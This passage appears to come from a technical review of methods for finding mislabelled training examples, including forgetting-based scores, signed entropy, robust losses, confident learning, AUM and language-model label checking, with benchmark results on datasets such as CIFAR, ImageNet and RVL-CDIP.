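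The method needs only the probabilities that training already produces, so the main added burden is storing them. It is meant to recover correct examples that AUM or a loss threshold has rejected, and Pan and colleagues report that it does so without also recovering many mislabelled ones.

*Late Stopping* (2023) trains a network for longer than usual and records when the network first predicts each example's given label for a set number of epochs in a row. The method relies on the network reaching that point sooner for hard but correctly labelled examples than for mislabelled ones.

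### Forgetting on a second dataset

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, continue training on new data and observe which of the old examples the network forgets:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train on A until the network fits every label, including the wrong ones.
3. Keep the weights and continue training on B alone.
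4. For each example in A, record the epoch of this second training after which the network never again predicts its given label.

When a network trained on half A is then trained on half B, an early change in its answer for an example from A suggests that the example's label is wrong. Half B contains thousands of cars labelled "automobile", and training on them pushes the network to change its answer for a car in A labelled "truck". Few pictures in B resemble a correctly labelled truck in A that was photographed from behind, so training on B does little to change the network's answer for that truck.

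Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. At some point in the second training, the classifier has very probably switched its answer for a mislabelled example from a common group but kept its answer for a rare example. With unlimited training it forgets the rare example too, and its answer there becomes no better than chance. The proof assumes that the rare group has nothing in common with the common groups. A rare dog that looks rather like a cat would break this assumption, and the cats in B would push the network to call it a cat.

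In a test of the method, 10% of the labels were flipped at random, and the table gives the AUROC for finding them. "Learning time" is the epoch in the first training after which the network always predicts the given label.

| Dataset | Confidence | Forgetting count | Learning time | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
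| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

In Maini and colleagues' results, confidence does slightly better than second-split forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the number of epochs in which the network gets the example right does better on CIFAR-100 (0.899). This contradicts their statement that second-split forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset. The combination of learning and forgetting times comes first or ties for first on every dataset. The forgetting count does worse than chance on three datasets, which fits the prediction that a raw count makes labels the network learns very late look easy.

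These AUROC values compare wrong labels with all correct ones, most of which are easy. To study rare examples, Maini and colleagues used the 20 broad groups into which CIFAR-100 sorts its classes, such as trees, which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. They trained a network to predict the group, keeping 500 pictures of one class in each group, 250 of the next, and so on down to about 31. Across 20 random versions of this dataset, learning time depended strongly on the size of the class, while second-split forgetting time hardly did, so rarity alone doesn't make the network forget an example early. The dataset had no planted errors, so this experiment doesn't directly compare rare examples with wrong labels.

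In another test, Maini and colleagues did mix wrong labels with hard but correctly labelled pictures. They merged four MNIST digits with four CIFAR-10 classes, so that a handwritten 0 and an airplane shared a label, and made 10% of the labels wrong. The network learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures as slowly as the wrong labels, but it forgot the wrong labels much sooner. However, the CIFAR-10 pictures are harder than the digits without being rare. The only data that contained both wrong labels and truly rare examples were artificial points. On these, the network forgot the wrong labels quickly and the rare examples slowly when the wrong labels were in common groups. When the wrong labels were in rare groups, the network forgot them about as slowly as the rare examples, because half B contained almost nothing to correct them.

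The network can also forget atypical but correctly labelled pictures early. In a network trained only to tell horses from airplanes, the earliest forgotten examples included airplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones, because the network had been relying on the background. Deleting the earliest forgotten examples would remove the pictures most likely to correct that reliance.

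Maini and colleagues added only random label errors. Instance-dependent errors, such as a boxy car labelled as a truck, would probably be harder to find this way, because the trucks in half B would help the network keep predicting the wrong label. If annotators made the same mistake in half B, it would reinforce that label further.

Training on each half in turn takes about as much computation as training once on all the data, but it scores only the examples in half A. Scoring half B as well means swapping the halves and repeating both trainings, which doubles the computation. The learning rate for the second training also matters, since at a very low rate the network forgets almost nothing. The score is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning time.

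### Extra views of the same picture

Augmentation replaces a training image with an altered copy, such as a mirrored or cropped version, and keeps the label. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) uses it to test whether more information helps the network learn a hard example. Altered copies should help with a rare but correctly labelled dog, but not with a cat labelled "dog", because the other cats in the training set are labelled "cat".

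One study used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the images were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. Under one definition of "atypical", the atypical images appeared once in the training set and the typical ones twice. Under the other, the atypical images were the 20% that scored lowest on an existing measure of how well an image fits the rest of the dataset. The researchers trained a WideResNet for 60 epochs and ranked the images during training by the probability the model assigned to their given labels.

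D'souza and colleagues found that, without augmentation, the ranks of atypical and mislabelled images overlapped heavily and were indistinguishable by the end of training. Applying flips and crops to every image moved the atypical images up the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom, until the network began to memorise the mislabelled images late in training. Targeted augmentation, which altered every image for three epochs and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities, separated the two groups best, and the separation lasted for the whole run. They report these results as plots of ranks, without AUROC, so the results are hard to compare with those of other methods.

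Their explanation is that targeted augmentation gives the network more chances to learn the atypical images. The separation may instead arise because a wrong label is harder to memorise on a picture that changes every epoch, while the network can quickly memorise an unchanged atypical picture. Exactly 20% of the images were mislabelled, and the method altered the lowest-ranked 20%. Once the ranking separated the two groups well, nearly all the altered images would have been mislabelled, and the atypical images would have received almost no augmentation. If this second explanation is right, the method depends on setting the altered share close to the true share of errors, which a user doesn't know.

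Targeted augmentation gave higher test accuracy than standard augmentation on CIFAR-10 (83.1% against 67.7% in the version with duplicated images), but lower on CIFAR-100 (48.8% against 54.3%).

Flips and crops take little computation, and the method needs only one training run. It requires a way to alter an input without changing its correct label, which is easier for photographs than for text or tables. D'souza and colleagues tested only random label errors, not errors that depend on the input, such as a boxy car labelled as a truck. Augmentation would probably help the network learn that kind of error as readily as a rare but correct example, because a mirrored boxy car looks just as much like a truck as the original.

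### Entropy with a sign

Entropy shows how unsure the network is, but not whether it agrees with the label. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, show a correctly labelled mole and a mole labelled "melanoma" whose entropy curves over training are nearly identical. Their remedy is to give the entropy at each epoch a plus sign if the network predicts the given label and a minus sign if it doesn't, and to add up the results:

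$$\text{SEI} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} s_e\,H(p_e), \qquad s_e = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction matches the given label} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $H(p_e)$ is the entropy at epoch $e$, and SEI stands for signed entropy integral. A strongly negative SEI suggests a wrong label. These are the values for the four pictures labelled "truck":

| Picture, labelled "truck" | Sum of entropy, no sign | SEI |
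|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| Truck from an odd angle | 2.11 | −0.11 |
| Car | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Blurred vehicle | 2.73 | +1.39 or −1.39 |

Without the sign, the mislabelled car looks like the easiest picture. With the sign, the car scores well below both trucks, and the atypical truck scores near zero because its negative early epochs and positive late ones almost cancel. One weakness of the formula is that the blurred vehicle's SEI depends on how the program breaks ties at a probability of 0.5, where an epoch's contribution jumps from −0.69 to +0.69. Another is that an epoch counts for more when the network contradicts the label hesitantly than when it does so confidently. An epoch contributes −0.67 if the network gives the label a probability of 0.4, but only −0.06 if it gives 0.01.

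Li and colleagues tested SEI on three sets of medical images, mostly with CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. They planted wrong labels, more often choosing classes that a classifier confuses with the true one. They measured detection by F1, which requires the user to set a threshold. Flagging every example gives a precision equal to the share of errors $\eta$ and a recall of 1, so the F1 is $2\eta/(1+\eta)$. The table adds that baseline, in percent.

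| Images | Share of wrong labels | Flag everything | Entropy, no sign | AUM | SEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10% | 18.2 | 35.3 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| Skin lesions | 50% | 66.7 | 63.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Retinas | 10% | 18.2 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Retinas | 50% | 66.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 73.0 |
| Prostate tissue | 10% | 18.2 | 51.8 | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| Prostate tissue | 50% | 66.7 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

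SEI beats AUM in every row, and the sign accounts for a large part of its lead over plain entropy. Li and colleagues didn't test the sign alone, which amounts to counting the epochs in which the network agrees with the label, so the results don't show how much the entropy adds. They report an F1 of about 80% on prostate tissue when 80% of the labels are wrong, and take it as evidence of robustness, but flagging every example would score 89%.

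The F1 scores don't separate hard valid images from other correctly labelled ones, so they don't show how many hard images SEI wrongly flags. The nearest evidence is the false-alarm rate for each class of prostate tissue with 50% label errors. It was 14% for benign tissue, the smallest class, and 22% to 26% for the three grades of cancer. Li and colleagues conclude that SEI doesn't remove minority patterns disproportionately. But benign tissue wasn't rare, at about a sixth of the patches, and it may be easier to recognise than the neighbouring grades of cancer.

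The planted confusions are asymmetric errors, not instance-dependent ones. SEI still outperformed AUM on labels with real errors, with an F1 of 83.6% against 80.3% on chest X-rays whose labels came from written reports, and 81.4% against 74.5% on CIFAR-100N, which human annotators had relabelled.

Tracking SEI lengthened each epoch on the prostate images by about 6.5%. It also needs a long training run. In one test on the same images, using only the first 50 of 150 epochs gave an F1 of 75%, compared with 82% using all 150. Runs as short as H-CAT's 10 or 20 epochs might lose part of the gain.

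### Loss functions that ignore hard examples

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, change what the network learns from, so that it fits fewer wrong labels in the first place. They test two replacements for the cross-entropy loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label:

- Blurry Loss is $-p^{\gamma}\ln p$. Below $p = e^{-1/\gamma}$ its slope reverses, so training lowers the label's probability further. For $\gamma = 0.5$ that point is 0.135.
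- Piecewise-zero Loss equals cross-entropy when $p$ is above a cut-off $c$ and zero otherwise, so examples below the cut-off stop affecting the weights. It takes over after one epoch of ordinary cross-entropy.

They combined these losses with AUM and with confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab. Confident learning trains a network on four fifths of the data, predicts labels for the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. The version used here flags an example if the given label is improbable and another class is much more probable. The table gives F1 on CIFAR-100 with uniform errors. Generalised cross-entropy is an older loss designed for noisy labels.

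| Wrong labels | Confident learning, cross-entropy | Confident learning, generalised cross-entropy | Confident learning, Piecewise-zero | AUM, cross-entropy | AUM, Blurry | AUM, Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.628 | 0.652 | 0.667 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| 30% | 0.680 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.891 |
| 40% | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.886 |

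AUM does better than confident learning at every error rate. These AUM runs used the fake-class threshold that H-CAT leaves out, so they give some evidence that the threshold works on uniform errors. The comparison isn't clean, because AUM used a network trained for 150 epochs and confident learning used a pretrained network trained for ten.

Piecewise-zero Loss helps AUM a great deal at 10% errors but hurts it at 30% and 40%. With confident learning, it always beats cross-entropy in these experiments, but its lead over generalised cross-entropy is at most 0.025. In the confident-learning runs, Pellegrino and colleagues report the best $\gamma$ or $c$ for each dataset and error rate, but use recommended settings for the older losses. A lead of that size may come from this tuning, which someone with real data couldn't do because it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

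These losses could make rare examples harder to tell from wrong labels. Suppose the cut-off is 0.025 and, after the first epoch, the network gives the correct label of a rare picture a probability of 0.02. The picture then has no effect on training, and the network learns it only if training on similar pictures raises that probability above the cut-off. Otherwise its margin stays as low as a mislabelled picture's. The losses should widen the gap between easy and hard examples, but they don't separate one type of hard example from another. The experiments contain no planted rare examples that could test this.

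Pellegrino and colleagues tested their two losses, Blurry and Piecewise-zero, on human labelling errors, using confident learning on three relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two losses came first and second on all three. On one, F1 was 0.745 for Piecewise-zero and 0.742 for Blurry, against 0.741 for generalised cross-entropy and 0.700 for cross-entropy. Robust losses therefore seem to help with human errors, but the new ones barely improve on generalised cross-entropy there.

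The new losses add almost no computation to a single run. On one graphics processor, a run took about ten minutes for confident learning and two and a half hours for AUM, and trying several settings multiplies that time.

### Wrong labels that the network learns early

All the methods so far look for wrong labels among examples that the network has difficulty fitting, but some wrong labels are easy to fit. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of an airplane above a wide stretch of sea, labelled "ship". A network that has learned to associate sea with ships fits this label within a few epochs, so the picture ranks among the easy examples.

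Yuan and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images instance-dependent wrong labels, leaving 20,000 wrong labels and 30,000 correct ones. They counted an example as learned once the network had predicted its given label in two consecutive epochs, and sorted the mislabelled examples into five groups of 4,000 by when they were learned. They then trained new networks on the 30,000 correct examples plus one group at a time. The group learned earliest reduced test accuracy the most. A network that had already trained on only the correct examples also learned this group fastest, so these errors were easy to learn in more than one training run.

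Models learn some label errors early because the images resemble their wrong class. In a test with 20% instance-dependent errors, Yuan and colleagues used features from early in training to measure each mislabelled image's distance from the centres of its wrong class and its true class. The median ratio of the first distance to the second was 0.83 for the errors learned early and 3.92 for the others. Of the errors learned early, 54% lay closer to the wrong class, compared with 5% of the others.

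This weakens methods that rely on timing. Yuan and colleagues kept the 60% of CIFAR-10 examples that looked most reliable, either by small loss or by the learning time used in *Late Stopping*, and counted the wrong labels among them. In all four datasets, 40% of the labels were wrong. "Pair-flip" errors replace the label of each class with that of one particular other class.

| Errors | Wrong labels left, small loss | Wrong labels left, early learning | Images that Early Cutting removes | Share of those that are mislabelled |
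|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.4% | 4.6% | 98 | 56% |
| Asymmetric | 4.8% | 3.4% | 191 | 95% |
| Pair-flip | 10.9% | 10.2% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 11.1% | 12.5% | 300 | 91% |

Selecting examples by learning time leaves fewer than half as many uniform label errors as selecting by loss, but slightly more instance-dependent ones. Pan and colleagues' trend test should have the same weakness, because the probability of "ship" rises fastest for an airplane above the sea.

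The last two columns describe Early Cutting, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose. It rechecks the early-learned examples with a later version of the network, from the point at which it begins to overfit. An early-learned example is suspect if it meets three conditions at that point:

- Its loss is among the highest 10%, so the network now disagrees with the label.
- The network's confidence in the class it predicts is among the highest 20%.
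- The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is among the smallest 20%, so small changes to the picture would hardly change the loss.

Early Cutting uses a later network, which is unusual because later networks have memorised more wrong labels. But a later network is also better at telling an airplane from a ship, so it may predict a different class for an image whose label it fitted early on. It can't detect errors that it still fits. For instance-dependent errors, Early Cutting removed 300 images, of which about 274 were mislabelled. The selected set still contained well over 3,000 wrong labels, so one pass found fewer than a tenth of them. Test accuracy still rose from 83.1% to 84.3%, which fits the finding that errors learned early do the most damage. For uniform and pair-flip errors, about half of the removed images had correct labels.

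The recheck adds less than 1% to the training time, but the full method repeats the selection over several rounds and trains again in each one. Yuan and colleagues used the same cut-offs for all their datasets, and varying them over a wide range reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They warn that Early Cutting could fail on unbalanced datasets. If a class has few examples, the later network may confidently assign its valid members to a more common class, making them look the same as mislabelled examples that the network learned early. The method would then delete correctly labelled pictures from the classes with the fewest examples.

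## Label errors made by people and automatic labellers

When label errors come from people or labelling programs instead of an experimenter, researchers have to work out afterwards which labels are wrong. In most studies, people recheck the examples that a method has flagged. This measures precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, but not recall, the share of all wrong labels that were flagged, because nobody checks the unflagged examples. A method that flags 100 labels, 90 of them wrong, may have found nearly every error in the dataset or a tiny fraction of them.

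The correct label can also be uncertain. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, consider an input that belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%. They define a label as wrong if its true probability is below a chosen threshold, so whether the rarer label is an error depends on that threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities for real data, so researchers rely on human reviewers' judgements instead.

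### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab. It uses only predictions for examples the model didn't train on, because the model may have memorised any wrong labels it did train on.

1. Get class probabilities for every example by holding out one part of the dataset at a time.
2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
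3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. This is the example's likely true class.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and likely true class, and scale the counts up to the number of examples with each given label.
5. Add up the pairs that disagree. This gives an estimate of the number of errors. Flag that many examples, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability relative to the best other class.

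Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "automobile" and 0.6 for "truck". A picture labelled "automobile" with probabilities of 0.38 for automobile and 0.62 for truck reaches only the truck threshold, so it counts as a truck mislabelled as an automobile. A picture labelled "truck" with probabilities of 0.7 for automobile and 0.3 for truck reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted, even though automobile has the higher probability. The thresholds adjust for classes on which the model is generally too confident or not confident enough. If 100 of 1,000 pictures labelled "automobile" reach a threshold and 5 of those 100 count as trucks, the method estimates that 50 of the 1,000 are trucks.

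Like AUM, the ranking in step 5 uses a margin, but it computes the margin from probabilities on held-out data and doesn't average over epochs. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, though real errors usually depend on the picture too. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds the errors exactly if this assumption and some conditions on the model's probabilities hold.

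A flagged label can also be true. The method estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labelled "projectile", which is true of a missile, but ImageNet has a separate class for each.

### How many flagged labels people confirm

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets, using the test set where one existed. They showed flagged examples to paid online workers, five per example. The workers chose between the given label, the label the model predicted, both, or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it.

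The last column of the table gives a stricter measure, the share of checked examples for which a majority of the workers chose the model's label.

| Dataset | Content | Flagged | Checked | Label confirmed wrong | Majority chose the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 275 | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 2,235 | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
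| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 307 | 90% | Not reported |

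On average, people confirmed 51% of the flags. Precision was lowest on the datasets with the cleanest labels. On CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed 54 errors in 10,000 pictures. One in five flagged pictures was a confirmed error, whereas checking pictures at random would have found one error in about 185.

On IMDB, 552 of the 725 "confirmed" errors were reviews on which the workers reached no majority. Many of these reviews are probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

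Some of the false alarms were atypical examples, such as an airplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close-up of one part of an old sewing machine. People accepted both labels. Scores based on held-out predictions can therefore confuse rare examples with mislabelled ones, as scores computed during training do.

### How many errors the flags miss

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged, to measure the errors it had missed. For each of the 1,000 classes, the experts reviewed one random unflagged image and, where there was one, a random flagged image. They spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, but still disagreed at first on 23% of the images and settled those together.

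| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Given label correct | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| The model's label is correct | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels apply | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label applies | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Images flagged by confident learning were 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as unflagged ones, but there were eight times as many unflagged images. Applying each group's error rate to all 50,000 images gives about 2,250 errors among the flagged images and about 7,130 among the others, so confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors. By the same calculation, it found about 40% of the errors where the model's label was correct. These estimates are rough because the sample has one image per class, but the review of flagged images alone gave ImageNet an error rate of 6%, while the expert review gave one near 20%.

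The labels that confident learning flags as doubtful can also differ from those that people doubt. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10, where many people had labelled each test picture, and reported that the errors found by confident learning did not match those that people recognised.

### AUM and Data Maps on real labels

Pleiss and colleagues applied AUM, with its fake-class threshold, to seven datasets whose label errors had not been added deliberately. WebVision50 and the two Clothing datasets contain web images labelled with the search terms that found them. People checked the labels of the other four.

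| Dataset | Share flagged by AUM | Test error, all data | Test error, flagged data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| Clothing1M | 10.7% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Pleiss and colleagues did not have anyone check the flagged images, so the table does not include precision or recall. If ImageNet's training labels are about as unreliable as the validation labels that the experts reviewed, AUM found at most roughly one in seven of the training set's label errors.

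The share of examples flagged also depends on dataset size. Clothing100K is a subset of Clothing1M, so the two should have about the same proportion of errors, yet AUM flagged 16.7% of one and 10.7% of the other. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that networks need more training to memorise a larger dataset. Users therefore can't treat the flagged share as an estimate of the error rate.

For Data Maps, Swayamdipta and colleagues judged some of the original labels by hand. In one hard-to-learn WinoGrande sentence, Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because somebody managed their fortune poorly. The recorded answer is "Joel", but it should be "Jason". In other hard-to-learn and ambiguous sentences, both answers were plausible. The hard-to-learn region was also less dense in WinoGrande than in SNLI, and they think this may be because WinoGrande's creators checked their labels more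 rigorously. This is consistent with label errors being concentrated in that region, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### A dataset in which people checked every label

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the most complete evidence on real errors. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Over about two years, seven student volunteers compared every page with written criteria for its category, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about.

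The reviewers found that 10.5% of the pages had wrong labels. About half of these pages fitted no category. Another 3.8% of all pages belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted several. The reviewers were unsure about a further 1%. Their agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement).

Only 1.5% of résumés had a wrong label, but 31% of letters did. The reviewers found that 84% of the letters they moved to another category were memos, and 87% of the invoices they moved were budgets.

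Larson and Leach argue that confident learning, AUM and loss-based scores all rely on errors being rare, because each checks labels using a model trained on the same labels. If the errors are frequent and consistent, the model learns them as a pattern. Larson and Leach report that confident learning's model was highly confident in the wrong labels.

One of their classifiers, a linear model that uses both the words on a page and features of its image, was trained on the original training labels and agreed with 93.1% of the 40,000 test labels. When they dropped the 4,720 test pages whose labels the review had apparently not confirmed, agreement rose to 96.8%. The classifier therefore disagreed with about 2,760 labels, of which about 1,630 were unconfirmed. Flagging every disagreement would have found unconfirmed labels with a precision of 59% and a recall of only 35%. The classifier reproduced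 the other 65% of the unconfirmed labels, even though it had never trained on those pages.

Near-duplicates are part of the reason. About 35% of the test pages have a close counterpart in the training set, such as the same form filled in for another order. Larson and Leach report agreement with and without these pages, and the difference between the two sets of figures shows that the classifier disagreed with 42% of the unconfirmed labels on pages without a counterpart and about 16% on pages with one. The counterparts presumably often carry the same wrong label. Cross-validation within a training set has the same weakness, because holding out one copy of a form leaves the others in the training data.

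### Why real errors are harder to find

People tend to repeat the same labelling errors, whereas uniform errors give similar examples conflicting labels. In RVL-CDIP, only about 12% of memos are labelled as letters. A network that had learned only what memos have in common would give the label "letter" a probability of about 0.12 on these memos, low enough for any of the scores to find the errors. But if one company's memos are nearly always labelled "letter", the network can learn that pattern and give the wrong label a high probability.

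Larger networks may learn such patterns more readily. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 pretrained networks on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, agreed most often with the original wrong labels but ranked 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet in the comparison, ranked last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones. Some of this reversal may have occurred because the researchers had flagged the images with a ResNet-50, which made similar networks likely to favour the corrected labels. ResNet-50 itself came second on those labels.

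Using a language model instead of people to label the data doesn't help much either. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech in TikTok comments, some on human labels and some on labels from language models. Of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on human labels, 2% to 14% had a predicted probability above 0.9. For classifiers trained on labels from language models, the share was 11% to 30% with one labelling model and 21% to 39% with another. The experiment didn't test error detection. But if a labelling model makes consistent mistakes and the classifier learns them with high confidence, a score based on that confidence will rank the mislabelled examples as easy.

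### Asking a general model to check each label

A general-purpose language model can judge a label without having trained on the dataset, so it can't have learned the annotators' habits from it. Larson and Leach gave four such models the text of each RVL-CDIP test page and asked for its category. In the table, every disagreement with the original label counts as a flag. The figures are calculated from the models' agreement with the labels before and after dropping the unconfirmed labels, using the better prompt for each model. The language models' figures cover the 38,377 pages with readable text.

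| Checker | Share of pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the dataset | 7% | 59% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 34% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29% | 30% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36% | 24% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 21% | 77% |

About 12% of the labels were unconfirmed, so a random list of pages would have a precision of about 12%. All four language models found about three quarters of the unconfirmed labels, twice as many as the trained classifier, but the reviewer would have had to read four to six times as many pages, most of them correctly labelled. The better language models did better mainly because they flagged fewer correct labels.

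Many of the false alarms probably occur because the models lack information about the dataset's conventions. In RVL-CDIP, a handwritten letter belongs under "handwritten", but a model given only the text can't detect the handwriting. Jev 1.13, which Larson and Leach also tested without training it on the dataset, recognised 3% of the handwritten pages from their text and 49% from the page image. For Llama 4 Maverick, a prompt grounded in the corpus raised agreement with the original labels from 67.6% to 73.8%, while recall hardly changed. All four language models in the table are small or dated, and a stronger model given the page image and the written criteria would probably raise fewer false alarms.

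Language models can also choose which labels people check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. Human reviewers found errors in about 42% of the annotations in samples of 275 and 100. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of strong language models by 11 to 23 percentage points, so many of the models' apparent mistakes were annotation errors. The paper also used a language model to pick out the annotations most likely to be wrong for reviewers to check, and reports that this substantially reduced the cost of the review without lowering its quality. With about 42% of annotations wrong, however, even a random list would have a precision of about 42%.

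### Labels made by rules

Many organisations label text and tables with simple rules, such as counting a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Where the true labels are also available, the rules' mistakes provide realistic label errors without a new human review. George and colleagues trained about three million models to compare detection methods on 19 such datasets, in which between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong.

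Each method can be described as a way of probing a trained model, with four parts: the model, the quantity measured, the set of models or training stages to measure it on, and the way to combine the results. Changing one part gives a new method. For example, AUM's margins can also come from gradient-boosted trees, measured as each tree is added.

No method was clearly best. AGRA, which compares the direction of an example's gradient with the average gradient of other examples, did well fairly consistently. AUM and a version of VoG also did so when George and colleagues applied them to models simpler than neural networks. Forgetting counts did poorly, though George and colleagues caution that they hadn't tuned every method carefully. The methods' results overlapped so much that the best choice probably varies by dataset.

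The same comparison was repeated with 30% of the labels replaced at random. A method's performance on a dataset with random errors had no clear relation to its performance on that dataset with errors made by rules. Performance was measured by the loss of a classifier trained after filtering, which also depends on which correct examples the filter removes. Even with that limitation, the result is a reason not to choose a method by its rank on uniform noise, which most comparisons encourage readers to do.

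George and colleagues also measured AUROC directly. Each method found errors better on datasets where its underlying model classified better. Because this compares datasets, it may only mean that errors are easier to find in easier tasks.

Setting the threshold was harder than computing the ranking. Filtering usually helped when the threshold was tuned on a small set of clean labels. When the test labels came from the same rules as the training labels, tuning most often resulted in removing nothing, because a classifier that reproduced the rules' errors looked accurate. A user with no clean labels therefore can't tune these methods in the ordinary way.

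### What calibration changes

Chibane and colleagues used the same 19 datasets to test whether calibrating the model's probabilities improves detection. They tested AUM, Cleanlab, Small Loss and Consensus, which counts how often models that didn't train on an example predict its given label. Calibration lowered the final classifier's test loss on 12 to 16 of the datasets, depending on the method and the type of calibration, and the improvement was statistically significant for every method. On Amazon reviews with AUM, calibration cut the loss from 0.58 to 0.34, close to the 0.33 achieved with perfect filtering.

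Fifteen of the 19 datasets have only two classes, which limits how calibration can change the ranking from a single-model score such as Small Loss. Calibration moves all the predicted probabilities for a class up or down but keeps their order, so it can swap two examples in the ranking only if their given labels differ. Suppose a spam filter gives spam probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 to two messages labelled "spam", and 0.6 to one labelled "legitimate". The given labels then have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first message looks most suspicious. If calibration changes the spam probabilities to 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8, the given labels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.2, and the message labelled "legitimate" looks most suspicious.

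Calibration corrects how many examples each class contributes to the list of suspected label errors. It doesn't change the order within a class, so it can't help if the model ranks an unusual but genuine spam message as more suspect than a legitimate message mislabelled "spam". Combining several calibrated models can change that order, but only indirectly.

Chibane and colleagues do not report precision among the flagged examples. They measure the loss after filtering, which partly reflects something other than detection. On one dataset, Bioresponse, filtering with calibrated AUM gave a loss of 0.67, lower than the 0.72 from removing exactly the mislabelled examples. Calibration also needed clean labels to improve the results. When they calibrated on labels from the same faulty rules, the results were no better than without calibration, though not significantly worse.

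Simpler ways of balancing the classes helped less. Shifting each class's average probability to the same level, a method from earlier work, made little or no difference in Chibane and colleagues' tests. George and colleagues found no consistent benefit from filtering each class separately to keep the same share of each, possibly because some classes have more wrong labels than others. In RVL-CDIP, removing the same share of letters as of résumés would either leave most of the mislabelled letters or throw out many correctly labelled résumés.

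## Indirect evidence from removing or resampling data

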